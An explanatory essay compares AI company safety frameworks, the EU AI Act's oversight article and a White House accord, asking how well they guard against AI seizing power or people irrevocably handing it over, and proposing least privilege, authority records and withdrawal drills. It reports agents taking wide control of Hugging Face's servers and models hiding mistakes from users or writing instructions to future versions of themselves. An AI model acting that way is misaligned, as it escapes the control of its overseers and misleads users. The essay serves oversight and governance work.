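OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are voluntary policies on the worst risks from the companies' models. Anthropic also has a usage policy that sets conditions for its customers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump.

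| | Limits on what a system could take | Limits on what people may give it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Yes | Only within OpenAI and in its own releases | April 2025; OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Partly, because reliance and access can trigger more scrutiny | Version 3.4, from 8 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Few | Yes, for some high-risk uses | From 12 November 2026 |
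| AI Act, Article 14 | Few | Partly, because a person must be able to override or stop the system | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| White House accord | None reported | None reported | Signed 29 September 2026 |

OpenAI's framework covers three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. To show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, OpenAI can argue that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, or that monitoring and restricted permissions would stop it. These arguments correspond closely to capability, motive and opportunity.

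OpenAI's framework does much less about people giving power to an AI than about an AI seizing it. OpenAI has to review a new frontier model or a significant change in how it offers an old one, but a hospital can put an existing model in charge of its beds without triggering a review. OpenAI also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If people gradually handed over authority and grew richer as a result, the handover could become irreversible before any such harm occurred.

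In 2025 OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying that it would deal with the risk through its usage rules and monitoring. Mowshowitz strongly objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The omission matters here because a system could use persuasion to get access that it would otherwise have to steal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, does cover harmful manipulation. But OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory, and its examples are influence campaigns and election interference, which are quite different from an agent talking a manager into giving up a password.

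Anthropic's policy comes closer to covering both routes. One of its thresholds covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals and deceive people. A model could therefore cross the threshold without becoming more capable, because people had come to depend on it. Anthropic thinks a developer should then make a strong case that the system won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. That case addresses only seizure, so a developer could make it successfully even if none of its staff could work without the system.

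Anthropic also commits itself to less than it recommends. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the only commitment Anthropic makes at this threshold regardless of its competitors is to describe its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. Anthropic did so in its *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that its models are unlikely to be good at covert action, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. The report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, a distinction that would be just as useful for assessing grants of power.

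A developer would cross another of Anthropic's thresholds, on the automation of research, if AI could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is close to the second condition. Anthropic plans to respond partly by keeping records of all critical development work and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. This would help detect a seizure of power, but it would also delegate more of the checking to AI.

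Anthropic's usage policy limits grants of power more directly. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that customers in areas such as health, law and finance need a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. If Claude controls hardware by itself, a qualified person has to watch and be able to stop it. Anthropic can write such conditions into its contracts, but it may struggle to tell whether reviewers read the recommendations before approving them.

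Article 14 has a similar aim. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people in charge can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer), disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The high-risk category includes many uses in hiring, lending and policing. It excludes military and national security uses, and doesn't list AI research. Article 14 doesn't limit how much an organisation may delegate or require it to show that it could manage without the system.

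Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. But the EU's rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and OpenAI's document for meeting them covers loss of control. The EU's rules on the power a model could take will therefore have applied for more than two years before its main rules on the power people may give it.

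The White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. A company could use its internal controls to restrict an agent's permissions or to test whether staff can work without it, but neither report says the accord requires either, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei has proposed a stricter law, under which developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. This would limit how much power AI companies could give their own systems, and Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage to appear first inside these companies. The law would not stop a bank or hospital from delegating too much to an approved model.

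### Measures against a seizure

A capability threshold helps a developer decide when to strengthen safeguards only if the developer notices in time that a model has crossed it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

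Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part, appeared to show that OpenAI had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI's framework called for halting further development at that level until the company had worked out adequate safeguards. If the experts were right, OpenAI's models had crossed the threshold before the company recognised it, so the threshold had not triggered stronger protection by the time of the attack.

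Containment is useful even when nobody is sure about a system's abilities or motives, because it reduces the system's opportunities. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It assesses whether its protections are sufficient given a model's access as well as its capabilities. OpenAI also argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

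Containment gets harder once people start using a system, because an agent that can't reach a company's files can't do much of the company's work. OpenAI accepts that it must then depend more on alignment and on controls around the model. Preventing a seizure then depends partly on what people decide to give the system.

### Measures against an irrevocable grant

The simplest way to limit a grant is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its current task. An agent that installs updates on Sunday night doesn't need access to the payroll, and by Monday it doesn't need any access. Least privilege also makes a seizure harder, as the calculation above suggests. But staff have to approve more requests, and they may start approving them without reading them.

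Organisations also need records of the authority they have delegated. OpenAI's framework suggests logging an agent's actions in a database that nobody can edit, but such a log shows only what the agent did. A record of authority would list the decisions an agent may make without asking, who gave that permission, when it expires, and who would take over if the agent stopped. Staff could then see that an agent which had started by recommending refunds of up to $50 was now setting prices. Each change might have been sensible, and perhaps no employee remembers all of them.

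Finally, people should test whether they can withdraw authority. Hospitals regularly run their backup generators to find faults before a power cut. A bank could similarly process loans without its AI agent for one day every three months. If staff processed 60% of the usual number on the first day and 30% a year later, the bank would know it was losing the ability to do without the agent. A hospital could not responsibly switch off a system that was keeping patients alive, but it could test one ward at a time or go back to an earlier version.

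OpenAI has built a way to stop its research systems quickly. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), each research job now needs an identifier from a service called Control Room. Before a model produces any output, its software checks whether the job still has permission to run. If somebody has cancelled the job, the output stops within 35 seconds. It also stops if Control Room fails. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

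That would make little difference if people were slow to notice a problem. In July, OpenAI's agents had internet access for eleven days before the alert that led to an investigation. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring system decides to stop a job. OpenAI has published no independent test results and hasn't said how often it has used the switch. Control Room covers research, where an interruption mainly delays OpenAI's own work, so it can't show whether a customer could cope without the model.

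In 2025 OpenAI made safety drills a lower priority in its framework, in favor of continuous attempts to defeat its own safeguards. Those attempts can show whether a model could escape, but only a drill can show whether staff know whom to call, are willing to shut the model down, and can keep working afterwards.

### What alignment can and cannot do

Aligning a system reduces its motive to seize power. It does much less to stop people from giving the system too much power, because they can become dependent on a system that does exactly what they want. However well the system behaved, lost skills and pressure from competitors would make it hard for people to take that power back.

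Alignment could even encourage people to delegate more. In the example with dependent routes, suppose perfect alignment eliminated attempted seizures but also led people to trust the system more, raising the chance of broad access from 50% to 80%. The chance of an irrevocable grant would then rise from 10% to 16%, so the total risk would fall only from 18.4% to 16%.

A well-aligned system could also warn a manager that her staff were losing their skills, or decline authority that it thought people should keep. But a system aligned with a company may have little reason to refuse work that the company finds profitable. Irrevocably giving power to a system with good goals would still be much less harmful than giving it to one with bad goals, so alignment makes this route less dangerous even if it doesn't make it less likely.

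OpenAI seems to recognise that people could lose control by delegating. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports the company's warning that, as AI does more of the research, people may struggle to monitor or direct the work and could lose practical control over how AI develops.

### Whether the route matters if the result is the same

A critic could argue that the distinction doesn't matter, because people who have permanently lost power are equally powerless whether an AI system took it or they gave it away. Many cases, including most of the published scenarios, also involve some of both. On this view, it would be better to estimate one overall risk and reduce it by any available means.

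The critic is right about the final result, but people can act only before that point, and until then the two routes look very different. Before a seizure, a system may show signs of breaking rules or hiding what it does. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would regularly publish reports of such behaviour. The first six, described in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, included cases of models hiding mistakes from users and of models writing instructions for future versions of themselves. OpenAI cautioned that these cases don't show how common such behaviour is.

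People might give an AI power irrevocably without any reports of this kind, because every system could be working as intended. The warning signs would be that people check a smaller share of decisions, overrule fewer of them, and do worse each time they try to work without AI. Someone who followed only incident reports could see a good safety record and conclude that the risk was falling.

The two routes also leave different amounts of time to respond. The agents at Hugging Face gained wide control of its servers within hours, so any effective defence had to be in place already. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined over more than two years. Managers could have reversed the decline at any point, but nothing forced them to decide whether to do so.

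Preventing a seizure of power by a frontier model depends mostly on a few developers and the governments that regulate them, whereas decisions about giving AI power belong to hospital boards, bank managers, ministers and courts, most of whom never see a model before its release. A health regulator, unlike OpenAI, could make a hospital keep enough nurses who know how to run a ward without AI, and it would not need to understand how the model works. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for AI as a normal technology depends heavily on institutions of this kind continuing to refuse to give AI such power.

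The distinction is sometimes unimportant. If an agent is using its permissions to obtain more, the company should revoke them before discussing whether the agent took the access or was given it. Limiting agents to the permissions they need (least privilege) is a good idea in either case. The distinction matters more afterwards, when the company has to decide whether to fix its software, change its approval process or hire people.

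### If the power stays with a few people

These measures are designed to stop AI systems from gaining power over people. Some of them could do harm if a small group keeps control of its AI and uses it against everyone else, as in an AI-enabled coup. Suppose, again with invented figures and independent events, that there is a 10% chance of a seizure by AI, a 10% chance of an irrevocable grant and a 5% chance of a takeover by such a group. The chance of at least one of these is about 23%. If a company then halves the chance of a seizure to 5% by giving its chief executive sole control over its systems, but this doubles the chance of a human takeover to 10%, the overall chance is still about 23%.

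An assessment therefore has to identify who can change a system's goals, who would notice, and who could stop them. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers restrict what even their most trusted insiders can do, "up to and including the company's CEO". This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the final decision to release a model, although the board can reverse it. The board committees and outside auditors in the White House accord could be more useful against people than against a superintelligence, if they are independent of the executives they check.

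Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state endangers its rivals' survival if it builds and controls a highly capable AI, and endangers every state if it loses control of one. They expect rivals to threaten sabotage in both cases, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A government that proved its AI was perfectly obedient would reassure its own citizens that the AI would not seize power, but could alarm other countries even more.

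A test of withdrawal would also have to involve someone other than the person who benefits from the system. If only the chief executive can switch the AI off, a successful drill doesn't show that the board could stop him from using it.
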